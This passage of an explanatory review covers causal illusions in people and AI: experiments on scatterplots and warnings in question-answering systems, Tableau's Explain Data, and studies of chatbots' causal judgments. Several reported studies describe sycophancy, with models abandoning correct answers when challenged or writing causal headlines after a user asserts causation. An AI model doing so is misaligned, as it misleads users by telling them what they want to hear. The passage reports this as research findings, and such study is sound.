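None of the correlations in the first experiment was statistically significant, but the first three in the second experiment were. Blanco and colleagues attribute the difference to the 87 people in the first experiment who treated every patient and so had no untreated patients to think about. Excluding these people raised the first three correlations to between 0.31 and 0.34 in size. That analysis was unplanned, and the correlations in the second experiment, which was designed to avoid the problem, were only about half as large.

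The two experiments agree fairly well. With 200 people, a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.2 or more, so a correlation of 0.15 could easily be significant in one experiment but not in the other. The link is probably real but weak. Even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the differences in ratings. The researchers also tested whether people who readily correct a false impression have weaker illusions, and found no evidence that they do. After a standard correction for five comparisons, only the result for open-minded thinking in the second experiment remains significant.

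People who enjoy mental effort were no less prone to the illusion than anyone else, which suggests that thinking hard doesn't help unless people think about the right comparison. Blanco and colleagues conclude that thinking styles "do affect" how people interpret the evidence, but they found only a correlation. More attentive participants might be more likely both to describe themselves as open-minded and to notice that the untreated patients recovered.

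### Tests that would separate the explanations

Changing the order of the patients would test whether people build a link step by step from coincidences. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the same 48 patients should produce a higher rating if the treated patients who recovered come last. If people instead compare two recovery rates and give one of them less weight, the order shouldn't matter. Asking separate groups for one rating each, after 48, 120 or 288 patients, would show whether the illusion rises and then falls, as it should if people learn slowly.

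To test whether readers take a stated correlation as a hint that one thing causes the other, researchers could tell half of them that a computer picked the sentence at random from a list of correlations. Those readers would know that nobody chose to mention the link, so they should infer a cause less often if the hint explanation is right. Under the other explanations, being told this should make little difference.

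Researchers could test the Bayesian explanation by telling people how often correlations appear without a causal link. Suppose people start with a 0.3 probability that a causal link exists, and 90% of real causes produce a correlation. After seeing a correlation, they should raise that probability to 0.79 if only 10% of non-causal cases also show one, but keep it at 0.3 if 90% do. People who give the same rating in both cases are not following Bayes' rule, even if their average rating looks sensible.

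If people stop at the first explanation they think of, asking them to name another before they rate how much breakfast affects grades should lower their ratings. It should lower ratings of the useless medicine much less, because the main mistake there is failing to compare two numbers. Lessons that train people to consider other causes rely on the same idea.

To measure how much prior beliefs matter, researchers need the same people to rate a link before and after they see the data. But people may stick to their first answer to be consistent, so a second group should rate the link only after seeing the data.

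## What happens when a question-answering system backs a causal claim with a correlation?

Tableau, a program for charting data, has a feature named Explain Data that looks for reasons why a figure is high or low. In an example from *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, by Po-Ming Law, Leo Yu-Ho Lo and their colleagues, a user asks why Massachusetts has the highest average math score of any US state on the ACT, a college admission test. Explain Data responds with a scatterplot showing that states with lower rates of teenage pregnancy tend to have higher scores. The researchers think this answer suggests that the low pregnancy rate may lead to the high scores, and they doubt that it does.

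Tableau's own wording is more careful. The caption under the chart mentions only a correlation, and the help page *How Explain Data Works* states that the feature provides no information about causality. But the user asked why, and the software presented the correlation as an explanation. The help pages are also inconsistent. In an example about Boston bicycle rentals, Tableau's *Explanation Types in Explain Data* says that "one possible reason why trip distance is high" is that the average rental time is also high. People who ride further keep their bicycles longer, so the longer distances could just as well cause the longer rental times.

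The feature chooses its explanations by how well they predict, a Tableau data scientist writes in *Explain Data, Explained* (2022). For Massachusetts, the software would first fit a simple model to the other states. It would then add each unused column in turn, checking how much better the new model fits those states and how much closer it comes to the Massachusetts score, which was left out of the fitting. The columns that improve the model most become the explanations.

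Any column that rises and falls with the scores can do well on this test. If richer states have both fewer teenage pregnancies and higher scores, the pregnancy rate will predict the scores without affecting them. The data scientist says that Tableau can't detect spurious correlations or determine which way a cause runs. The best explanation may not be in the table. Most college applicants in Massachusetts take the SAT, and those who take the ACT tend to be strong students, so the state's high ACT average partly reflects who takes it.

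In two online experiments published in 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, Law and colleagues tested whether a correlation shown by a question-answering system makes people believe a doubtful causal claim, and whether a warning helps. Of the 200 people in the first experiment, 132 said they had never used a question-answering system. The system they saw gave one cause per question in a fixed sentence, whereas today's chatbots write whole paragraphs.

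### Choosing the claims

The researchers needed causal claims that real data appeared to support. They built a table of 258 facts about each US state, covering its population, health care and education, and calculated the correlation between every pair of facts. They kept the 1,522 pairs (about one in 22) with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. Even with only 50 states, chance alone would hardly ever produce a correlation that strong between two unrelated columns, so something must connect nearly all of these pairs. The link is probably often wealth, because rich and poor states differ in employment, health, housing and much else.

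Each pair also needed a state with an extreme value on both measures, so that one measure could serve as the answer to a question about the other. One researcher then picked 30 claims that seemed reasonable, 30 that seemed unreasonable and 30 that were hard to judge. To check this sorting, 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers voted on each claim. The first experiment used the three reasonable and three unreasonable claims on which voters agreed most, and the three hard-to-judge claims on which they were most divided.

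| Claim | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable** | | | |
| Low employment leads to high poverty | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Good access to exercise leads to more adults in excellent health | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| More teenage alcohol abuse leads to a higher share of driving deaths that involve alcohol | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unreasonable** | | | |
| Fewer obese adults lead to high house prices | 1 | 19 | 0 |
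| Fewer homes with internet access lead to more over-65s with no teeth | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Fewer deaths in car crashes lead to high ACT math scores | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| **Hard to tell** | | | |
| More smokers lead to more people with vision difficulty | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| High employment leads to fewer adults in poor physical health | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Less breastfeeding leads to low life expectancy | 7 | 5 | 8 |

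These votes measure how plausible a claim sounds, not whether it is true. Smoking is an established cause of macular degeneration, a common form of sight loss, yet the voters were split on the claim about smokers. All 20 accepted the claim about exercise, although wealthier places could have both more gyms and healthier people. Poor health keeps people out of work, so the claim about employment and health could reverse cause and effect.

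### What the scatterplot did

The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. Everyone saw the same nine questions in random order, such as why Mississippi's poverty rate is so high, and the same answers, such as that its low employment rate may be a factor that leads to the high poverty rate. The groups differed in what came with each answer:

- The first group saw only the claim.
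- The second also saw a scatterplot of the two measures across the states.
- The third also read a sentence describing the correlation, for example that poverty tends to increase as employment decreases.
- The fourth also read a warning that the scatterplot shows only correlation, and that correlation is not causation.

Participants then rated how much they agreed with the causal claim, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The statement they rated was slightly stronger than the answer they had read, because it left out "may be" and described low employment as a factor that leads to high poverty.

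| Average rating, first experiment (−3 to +3) | Claim only | With scatterplot | With scatterplot and description | With scatterplot, description and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reasonable claims | 1.95 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 1.65 |
| Agreement with unreasonable claims | −1.44 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Agreement with hard-to-tell claims | 0.04 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Trust in the system | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
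| Agreement that a scatterplot implies a cause | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.60 | 1.02 |

The scatterplot raised agreement with the hard-to-tell claims by 0.83 points and with the unreasonable ones by 0.97, and both increases were statistically significant. Average agreement with the unreasonable claims was still negative, so on the whole people went from rejecting them to doubting them. Agreement with the reasonable claims hardly changed, perhaps because it was already high.

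Law and colleagues had expected the scatterplot to matter only for the hard-to-tell claims, on which few people would have a strong view, because of Pandey and colleagues' findings on charts and prior opinions. The result for unreasonable claims contradicts this, since nearly all voters had called those claims unreasonable.

Part of the increase could be justified, because a correlation is some evidence of a cause, and people who saw a scatterplot had more evidence than people who saw only a claim. But the researchers had chosen every claim, even the silly ones, because it had a strong correlation behind it. Anyone who knew this could have predicted roughly what the scatterplot would look like, so seeing it should hardly have changed their mind. The same is true of any system that searches a large table for correlated columns and presents the best match as an answer. The participants didn't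 know how the claims had been chosen, and users of real systems may not know either.

The ratings of hard-to-tell claims give the clearest sign of an illusion, because they started almost exactly at 0 and the scatterplot moved them away from it. Law and colleagues argue that people who can't check a claim should stay skeptical, neither accepting it because it sounds reasonable nor ruling it out because it sounds odd. By that standard, the scatterplot improved the ratings of unreasonable claims, which moved closer to 0.

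### What the warning did

The fourth group saw the same material as the third, plus a warning. Agreement with reasonable claims was 1.65 with the warning and 2.13 without it, a significant difference. The warning did not significantly lower agreement with the other two kinds of claim, and that agreement was still significantly higher than in the group that saw only the claims. So adding a scatterplot and a description to a bare claim would increase belief in doubtful claims, even with a warning.

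The warning may well have affected reasonable and hard-to-tell claims about equally, although only the fall in agreement with reasonable claims was statistically significant. Agreement fell by 0.58 points for hard-to-tell claims and 0.48 for reasonable ones. The larger fall missed the threshold because the researchers corrected for comparing every pair of groups, six comparisons in all. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that it would have been significant on its own (p ≈ 0.02).

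For the unreasonable claims, the fall was only 0.29 points, and ratings varied about twice as much as for the reasonable claims. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The warning also didn't help people separate reasonable claims from unreasonable ones. The average ratings of the two kinds of claim differed by 3.4 points when people saw only the claim, 2.4 when they also saw the scatterplot and description, and 2.2 when they saw the warning as well. The scatterplot narrowed the gap by raising belief in unreasonable claims, and the warning, if anything, narrowed it a little more by lowering belief in reasonable ones.

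No group saw the warning without the description, or beside a bare claim. The description seemed to raise agreement slightly for all three kinds of claim, though not significantly, so part of the warning's effect may have been to cancel that rise. The warned group's ratings were lower than those of the group that saw only the scatterplot, by 0.39 for reasonable claims, 0.25 for hard-to-tell claims and 0.08 for unreasonable ones.

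Law and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that an ideal experiment would include or leave out each piece of information separately, but that the extra groups would make real effects harder to detect. That is true if researchers compare every group with every other. But half of all participants in such an experiment would see the warning, so with 200 people, researchers could compare 100 who saw it with 100 who didn't, twice as many as Law and colleagues compared.

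### A chart with a hidden variable

People can judge a claim about employment and poverty by common sense, whatever they think a scatterplot can show. Law and colleagues noticed this in a pilot study, so they ended the survey with a chart that common sense couldn't help with. All four groups saw the same scatterplot, which showed a strong correlation between child mortality in the US states and an unnamed "Variable X". After two questions to check that they could read the chart, participants rated how far they agreed that it implies that Mississippi's high child mortality is partly due to its high value of Variable X.

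Someone who knows that correlation is not causation should disagree. The average ratings were 1.82 in the claim-only group, 1.88 with scatterplots, 1.60 with descriptions and 1.02 with warnings. The warned group's average was significantly lower than each of the others, but people in that group still leaned toward agreeing, even though they had just read the warning beside nine answers.

When participants explained their ratings, 46% said they agreed because the scatterplot showed a correlation. One wrote, "If Variable X did not rise then child mortality would not rise." Only 17 of the 200 people disagreed because correlation is not causation.

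The first group had seen the nine answers without scatterplots, and it gave almost the same rating as the group that had seen nine scatterplots. People seem to have had the habit of reading a cause into a scatterplot before they used the system.

The wording of the question makes the ratings harder to interpret. A rating of +1 is not clearly a mistake if the person took "implies" in the everyday sense of "suggests". The warned group may also have remembered the slogan and guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Their lower rating shows that they remembered the warning for a few minutes and that it affected their answer about a new chart, but it's weaker evidence that they understood the reason for it.

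### Trust in the system

Participants rated their trust in the system from −3 to +3 before they saw the chart with the hidden variable. Average trust was 0.18 in the claim-only group and 0.98 in the warned group. The overall test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062), so Law and colleagues report no effect on trust. But they had predicted that the three groups who saw scatterplots would trust the system more than the claim-only group. Those three groups averaged 0.88, and a rough calculation suggests that a direct test of the prediction would have been significant (p ≈ 0.01), so showing the data probably did raise trust.

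The warned group had the highest average. There is no sign that warning people about what the evidence can't show made them doubt the system. Some people may see a system that admits its limits as more honest, but the experiment can't rule out that the warned group's higher average was due to chance.

The researchers also asked whether participants had noticed any flaws in the system's reasoning. In the claim-only group 28 of 50 people said yes, compared with 25 in each of the next two groups and 19 in the warned group. The warned group reported flaws least often even though the warning described one, but these differences could be due to chance. Of the 97 people who noticed flaws, 68 mentioned nonsensical answers, and 15 said the system confused correlation with causation.

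Most people seem to have judged the system by whether its answers made sense. About 40% of participants cited its nonsensical answers as a reason for distrusting it, while 9% said that it confused correlation with causation. Checking whether answers make sense is reasonable when a system sometimes gives silly ones, but it doesn't catch false answers that sound sensible.

### When every answer sounds reasonable

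Some of the results surprised the researchers, who had expected people to ignore the warning, as people often ignore browser messages that don't interrupt them. They suspected that the silly answers had made people pay attention to the warning, so they ran a second experiment with 200 new people, in which all nine answers came from the top of the list of reasonable claims.

This time the four groups did not differ significantly in agreement, trust, noticing flaws, or willingness to read a cause into the scatterplot with the hidden variable. The average trust rating was 1.70, compared with 0.71 in the first experiment, and only 35 people noticed a flaw, compared with 97. People in every group again tended to agree that the scatterplot implied a cause.

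Law and colleagues suggest that participants who trusted the system found the warning less relevant and ignored it. If so, warnings would become less effective as systems give fewer obviously wrong answers. That would be a serious weakness, because people need warnings more when a system's mistakes sound sensible than when they are absurd.

However, the two experiments don't show that the warning worked better in the first. Law and colleagues found a significant effect in the first and no significant effect in the second, but they didn't test whether the two effects differed. Two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide to writing and reviewing papers, describes inferring a difference without testing for it as a very common error.

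A difference between the warning's effects in the two experiments would have been hard to detect anyway. In the first experiment, the warning lowered agreement with reasonable claims by 0.48 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.18. If the warning had no effect in the second experiment, and the ratings there varied as much, the two effects would differ by 0.48 points with a standard error of about 0.26. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 16. If the warning had a smaller but real effect in the second experiment, the difference would be even harder to detect.

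The researchers would need to test both kinds of system in one experiment, with many more participants assigned to them at random. The published experiments had different participants, and most of the reasonable claims in the second had not appeared in the first.

### The people the researchers excluded

In the first experiment, Law and colleagues excluded 123 of the 323 people who took part (38%), for wrong answers to the questions about reading the scatterplot or gibberish in their written answers. They replaced the excluded people until each group had 50, and they describe the quality of the data as poor.

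*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that researchers distort their results when they exclude people because of something the experiment may have affected. Law and colleagues screened out careless participants with questions about reading a scatterplot, which they asked at the end. By then, three of the groups had looked at nine scatterplots, while the claim-only group had seen none beside its answers. That practice may have helped the other groups pass. If so, those who passed in the claim-only group would have been unusually good at reading charts, and perhaps also unusually skeptical of silly claims.

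Suppose careful readers rate the unreasonable claims at −1.5 on average and careless readers rate them at 0, whether or not they see a scatterplot. If, after exclusions, 90% of the claim-only group are careful but only 70% of the scatterplot group are, the averages will be −1.35 and −1.05. The scatterplot would seem to raise agreement by 0.3 points even though it had no effect. That is about a third of the increase that Law and colleagues found, so uneven exclusions could inflate the result, but they would have to be very uneven to produce all of it. The paper gives the total number of exclusions but not the number in each group, so the size of the problem is unknown.

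Checks of this kind are also imprecise. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which the same people took four attention checks. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, but the correlations between passing one check and passing another were only 0.41 to 0.47. Attentive people sometimes fail, and inattentive people sometimes pass by luck. Nakamura and Imai show that keeping only those who pass can bias the result in either direction.

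Law and colleagues could have asked the scatterplot questions before anyone saw an answer, when the four groups were still alike. But the questions might have made people think harder about the scatterplots that followed. Reporting the results for all 323 people alongside those for the 200 would have avoided both problems, though people who typed gibberish would have added a lot of noise.

### Why scatterplots can look both more and less causal

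In Law and colleagues' experiments, people found causal claims more believable with a scatterplot than with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues found that scatterplots looked less causal than bar graphs. These findings don't conflict, because the comparisons were different. Everyone in Xiong and colleagues' first experiment saw the data in some form, even if only as two averages in a sentence.

Both findings can be true if people are least convinced by a bare claim, more convinced by the same claim with a scatterplot, and most convinced by the claim with a two-bar graph. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement was 9 points higher on a 100-point scale with a bar graph than with a scatterplot. In the first experiment by Law and colleagues, adding a scatterplot raised agreement by an average of 0.63 points across the nine claims, or about 10% of the scale's length. The two gaps are similar in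 size, but the comparison is loose because the topics, the strength of the correlations and the participants all differed.

Xiong and colleagues found that the type of chart mattered about as much for plausible links as for implausible ones, whereas Law and colleagues found that the scatterplot mattered mainly for claims that people doubted. People who already accept a claim may gain little from seeing evidence for it, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

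The bar chart that Dragicevic and Jansen tested did not increase belief in a drug, but it only repeated numbers from the text. The scatterplots gave participants new information by showing that the two measures were strongly correlated across the states. Together, the experiments suggest that the scatterplots persuaded people through what they showed and not just by looking scientific. The small, non-significant effect of the written description fits this explanation, since participants had already seen the correlation in the chart.

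One remedy Law and colleagues propose is to hide the scatterplot until the user asks to see it. If the correlation itself persuades people, this will help only if the answer doesn't describe the correlation in words. Researchers could test this by showing people the same claim alone, with a sentence describing the correlation, with a scatterplot, or with a two-bar graph. If the sentence raised belief in the claim as much as the scatterplot did, hiding the chart would achieve little and would make the answer harder to check.

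## Do AI models present correlations as causes?

Unlike the question-answering system in the 2021 experiments, a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the same model may question a correlation in one conversation and base a plan on it in the next. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether this depends on the kind of request.

Okumura wrote six workplace scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In one, consultants wrote their reports 40% faster after their firm introduced it. No scenario included enough evidence to establish a cause. The consultants' firm, for example, might have improved its procedures at the same time. Each scenario had two versions. In the academic version, the model had to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the advice version, it had to help with a management decision, such as how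 to win a committee's approval for introducing AI.

Four models answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four, scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer passed if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation such as a confounder or reverse causation. In a second experiment, Okumura collected a new set of advice answers and replied to each with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

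| Answers that named a specific alternative explanation | Academic question | Request for advice | Request for advice (new set) | New set after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 18% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 7% | 73% |

Okumura concludes that the models can express causal caution but that a pull towards being helpful suppresses it when someone wants advice.

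### What the advice prompts left out

Okumura writes in the main text that both versions of each scenario had identical statistical content, but explains in the appendix that the advice versions deliberately leave out the figures. The appendix includes all the prompts. In one scenario, the academic version gives a correlation between investment in AI and staff cuts (r = 0.61). The advice version contains only the information that a company wants to present AI as a way to cut staff and needs help structuring the argument. Okumura calls the statistics a shared background, but each answer came from a separate session, so the model did not have them when it answered the advice versions.

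Five of the six advice prompts contain no data, so they can't test whether a model misreads a correlation it is shown. Only 1 of the 200 answers to those five prompts passed. The models rarely brought up causation when a manager asked how to carry out or sell a plan. That may be a serious failing, but it is different from presenting a correlation as a cause. Many human consultants would also answer "where should we start?" without mentioning confounders.

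The report-writing scenario is the only one whose advice version repeats the statistic. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 named an alternative explanation in all 30 of their answers, as they had in the academic version. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 4 of 10. This scenario accounted for 34 of the 35 advice answers that passed in the first experiment.

Okumura noticed that the model responded differently to the manager's prompt and attributes this to the wording. The manager asks "How should we judge this?", which invites an evaluation, while the other prompts are worded as if the decision has been made. That may be right, but the statistic in the manager's prompt explains the result equally well. To tell which explanation is correct, someone would have to give the model the statistic and ask for a plan.

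The academic prompts made high scores more likely because they were explicitly about causal relationships, and the follow-up sentence used the same phrase. The recovery shows that the models can produce the caveat when someone asks for it, but not that they would change their recommendation, since answers were scored only on what they mentioned.

Other weaknesses matter less. Okumura graded 50 answers without seeing the automatic judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 45. All 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's advice answers, so this check didn't cover the other models, the academic answers or the reconsidered ones. Still, scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 100% against 17%. Okumura also capped the Claude models' answers at 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which could have cut off caveats at the end, but GPT 5.5 had no cap and did no better.

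The significance tests treat the 60 answers in each cell as independent, though they came from six prompts, each answered ten times. All the prompts were in Japanese and about adopting AI, so the results may not carry over to questions about medicine or schools.

### Rejecting sound claims along with unsound ones

The evidence was weak in all of Okumura's scenarios, so a model that objected to every causal claim would have scored perfectly. A better test also includes sound claims, to measure whether models can tell them from unsound ones. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave five models 50 sound and 50 unsound causal claims and asked directly whether each was causal.

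In a separate test, Chang asked the models to judge the reasoning behind proposed interventions in 304 short cases. Chang then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a prompt such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink."

| Model | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims rejected | Interventions judged correctly at first | Judged correctly after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 88% | 85% |
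| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 62% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 97% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 82% | 21% |

When asked directly, the models almost never endorsed an unsound claim. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest on the intervention cases, rejected all 50 unsound claims. The two Claude models also rejected many claims that the evidence supported, so they would have looked excellent if judged only on the unsound ones.

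The challenge made both Claude models abandon about three-quarters of their correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave up only 13% of its correct answers and fixed 65% of its wrong ones. Okumura's follow-up sentence is milder, because it names a topic to think about and doesn't suggest that the answer was wrong. But a request to reconsider can make a model drop good answers as well as bad ones, and Okumura's scenarios couldn't show this because none of them had good evidence.

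### Useless medicines

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave three models the psychologists' contingency-learning task, which uses raw data instead of the verbal descriptions of evidence in Chang's cases. They generated 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patients in which treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate (ΔP = 0). Each model read a list of the patients, usually in the role of a hospital doctor, and rated how effective the treatment was.

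| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 21% |

The models rated "Medicine Y" and drugs with made-up names no lower than paracetamol and other established drugs, so knowledge of real drugs doesn't explain these ratings.

It's less clear that the ratings measure an illusion. People in similar experiments often average around 50, but Carro and colleagues had no human participants, and the recovery rates varied from set to set. The scale was one-sided, which inflates people's ratings too. In the paper, the scale runs from 1 to 100, but the correct answer is 0. If the prompts had the same inconsistency, the models had reason to avoid 0.

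The sets also contained no treatment that worked, so a model that answered 50 to everything would have looked as prone to the illusion as one that had misjudged the recovery rates. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme values, and they did not ask the models to reason step by step. All three models are now well out of date.

### Patterns that people see less strongly

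In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) recruited about 100 people for each of three tasks and compared them with nine models that each answered 100 times.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups and chose which group to pick a teammate from. One group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. The second task had the same structure, but participants read good and bad news about two companies and chose which to invest in. In the third, participants read about two events and rated how connected they might be from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". In one story, emails between your boss and a coworker surge the day before you learn that you won't be promoted.

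| Task | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the animal group with fewer statements | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rating of the connection between two events | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased answer in the first two tasks, but preferring the larger group isn't clearly a mistake. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every rate of good deeds from 0 to 100% is equally likely for either group. After reading the statements, that person should put the probability that the next deed is good at 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but anyone who has to choose should choose the larger group every time.

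In a more convincing control test, Mai and colleagues gave the larger group a slightly worse record than the smaller one (16 good deeds out of 24, against 9 out of 13), and GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time. It chose the same group 41% of the time when both groups had equally good records of equal length, so a preference for one group's name or animals may explain part of the result.

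The third task comes closest to a causal illusion. GPT-5.2 responded to the evidence: its average rating fell to 2.6 when the promotion decision came before the emails, and rose to 7.0 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the committee. When the only evidence was the suspicious timing, its average was 6.2. A surge of emails the day before is some evidence of a connection, so a rating above 4 can be reasonable, and people's average was also above 4. But GPT-5.2's average was almost two points higher than people's for the same story.

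Newer models' ratings were no closer to people's. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.4, GPT-4o 5.9, GPT-5 5.5 and GPT-5.2 6.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average rating, but it stayed 11% above people's.

Mai and colleagues also lowered the ratings by changing the internal activity of three small models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that people can label. A reminder to consider uncertainty strengthened features related to weighing evidence and alternative explanations. The researchers then added the same feature changes directly, without the reminder. The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.5 for a Llama model and from 5.1 to 4.0 for a Gemma model, and answer quality fell by about 5%.

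### Familiar names and unfamiliar data

A model may also ignore the data and answer from what it associates with the words. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, invented data on a drink's effect on health and changed only its brand name. Whatever the data showed, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was good for people when it was called HealthPlus and bad for them when it was called UltraSugar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial all four times. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

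Du and colleagues also tested ten models on 75 questions about common errors in causal inference. The best, o4-mini, averaged 41% of the available marks, and 43% when it could write and run code. Like Okumura's models, it did much better when the question pointed to the problem. Without code, it scored 61% on the easiest questions, which named the confounder and asked the model to adjust for it, and 18% on the hardest, which gave no hints.

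Relying on prior beliefs can also protect a model from a misleading correlation. *Leveraging LLMs to Infer Causality from Visualized Data*, a 2024 poster by Wang, Borland and Gotz, repeated their studies of causal priors with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 rated the same 56 pairs of variables, with and without charts. Charts changed its ratings less than they changed people's, and a strong association had no obvious effect. A chart with no trend lowered its ratings of links that people had found moderately plausible. On this test, GPT-4 was less likely than people to infer a cause from a chart, but it was also worse at learning from charts.

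### Models released since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Okumura's advice prompts on the models that came out in the second half of 2026. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on a harder task, which was to find a cause by experiment. Each test is set in an invented world where a hidden causal model generates all the data, so the researchers know the right answer.

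Several models were nearly perfect when the question named the causal effect to check. With the most structured setup tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 questions right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%, and GPT-6 Astra got only 62%.

The other test gave the models much less guidance. In each scenario, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre had fallen, and the model had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would restore it. To pass, it had to recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and correctly explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the scenarios, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) each passed fewer than 4%.

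Most of these failures were not causal illusions. In worlds where a confounder made the wrong variable look like the cause, the three leading models found a working fix 53% to 61% of the time. In worlds with two independent causes, they found one 0% to 6% of the time. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. Chen and colleagues scored fixes and causal accounts, not the explanations a chatbot would write for an ordinary reader.

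### Headlines and summaries

*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) reported the first test of how models write about correlations for the public. The team collected 100 abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo, and asked three models, in the role of journalists, to write a catchy headline for each. GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote causal headlines for about a third of the abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often, at a rate close to the 22% that Yu and colleagues found in press releases written by people.

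The researchers then changed the prompt so that the user, now in the role of the journalist, said the study had uncovered a causal relationship. All three models wrote causal headlines more often. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote them less often than the other two had without the false claim. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's beliefs sycophancy.

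The comparison with press releases is loose, because the press releases described real research and the abstracts were jokes, which invite playful headlines. Even the neutral prompt described the results as coming from "a recent scientific experiment". A causal headline is often right for an experiment, so the prompt's wording may explain some of the causal headlines.

Summaries by AI models can also overgeneralize, which means stretching a result to people or situations that the study didn't cover. This is a related fault, but a summary can overgeneralize without turning a correlation into a cause. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad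 generalization, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

### From the answer to the reader

No published experiment appears to have measured people's causal beliefs before and after a chatbot explains a correlation to them. The idea that careless answers give readers causal illusions is therefore an inference from experiments on other things.

AI answers could plausibly lead people to mistake correlations for causes. In the 2021 experiments, participants found doubtful causal claims more believable when the system showed a correlation beside them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 304 people gave their views on various statements before and after reading an AI-generated answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved them most towards the AI's position. Chatbots' management plans are often both detailed and moderately confident.

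Other evidence suggests that the effect could be small. In Hill and colleagues' statistics course, the wording of a finding made only a small difference to how confident students were that it was causal. In most of Okumura's advice prompts, the manager already assumed that AI would bring the benefit, so a chatbot that raised no doubts would only have left an existing belief in place.

Okumura also cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which using AI for a task beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgments by 19 percentage points. The researchers blamed overreliance on the AI, but they didn't examine which features of its answers misled people.

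Chatbots often cite sources in their answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust further. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some readers noticed whether a source fitted the answer.

Showing the calculation behind a claim about data may be enough to support it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people ten statements about an online shop's visitors. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the Python code behind them, and a third saw the statements with citations that opened a panel listing each step of the analysis and its result. In the first experiment, with 90 people, every statement was correct, and people who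 saw code or citations rated the statements as more accurate than people who saw only the statements. In the second, with 90 new people, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Average rating of accuracy, second experiment (−3 to +3) | Statements only | With code | With citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

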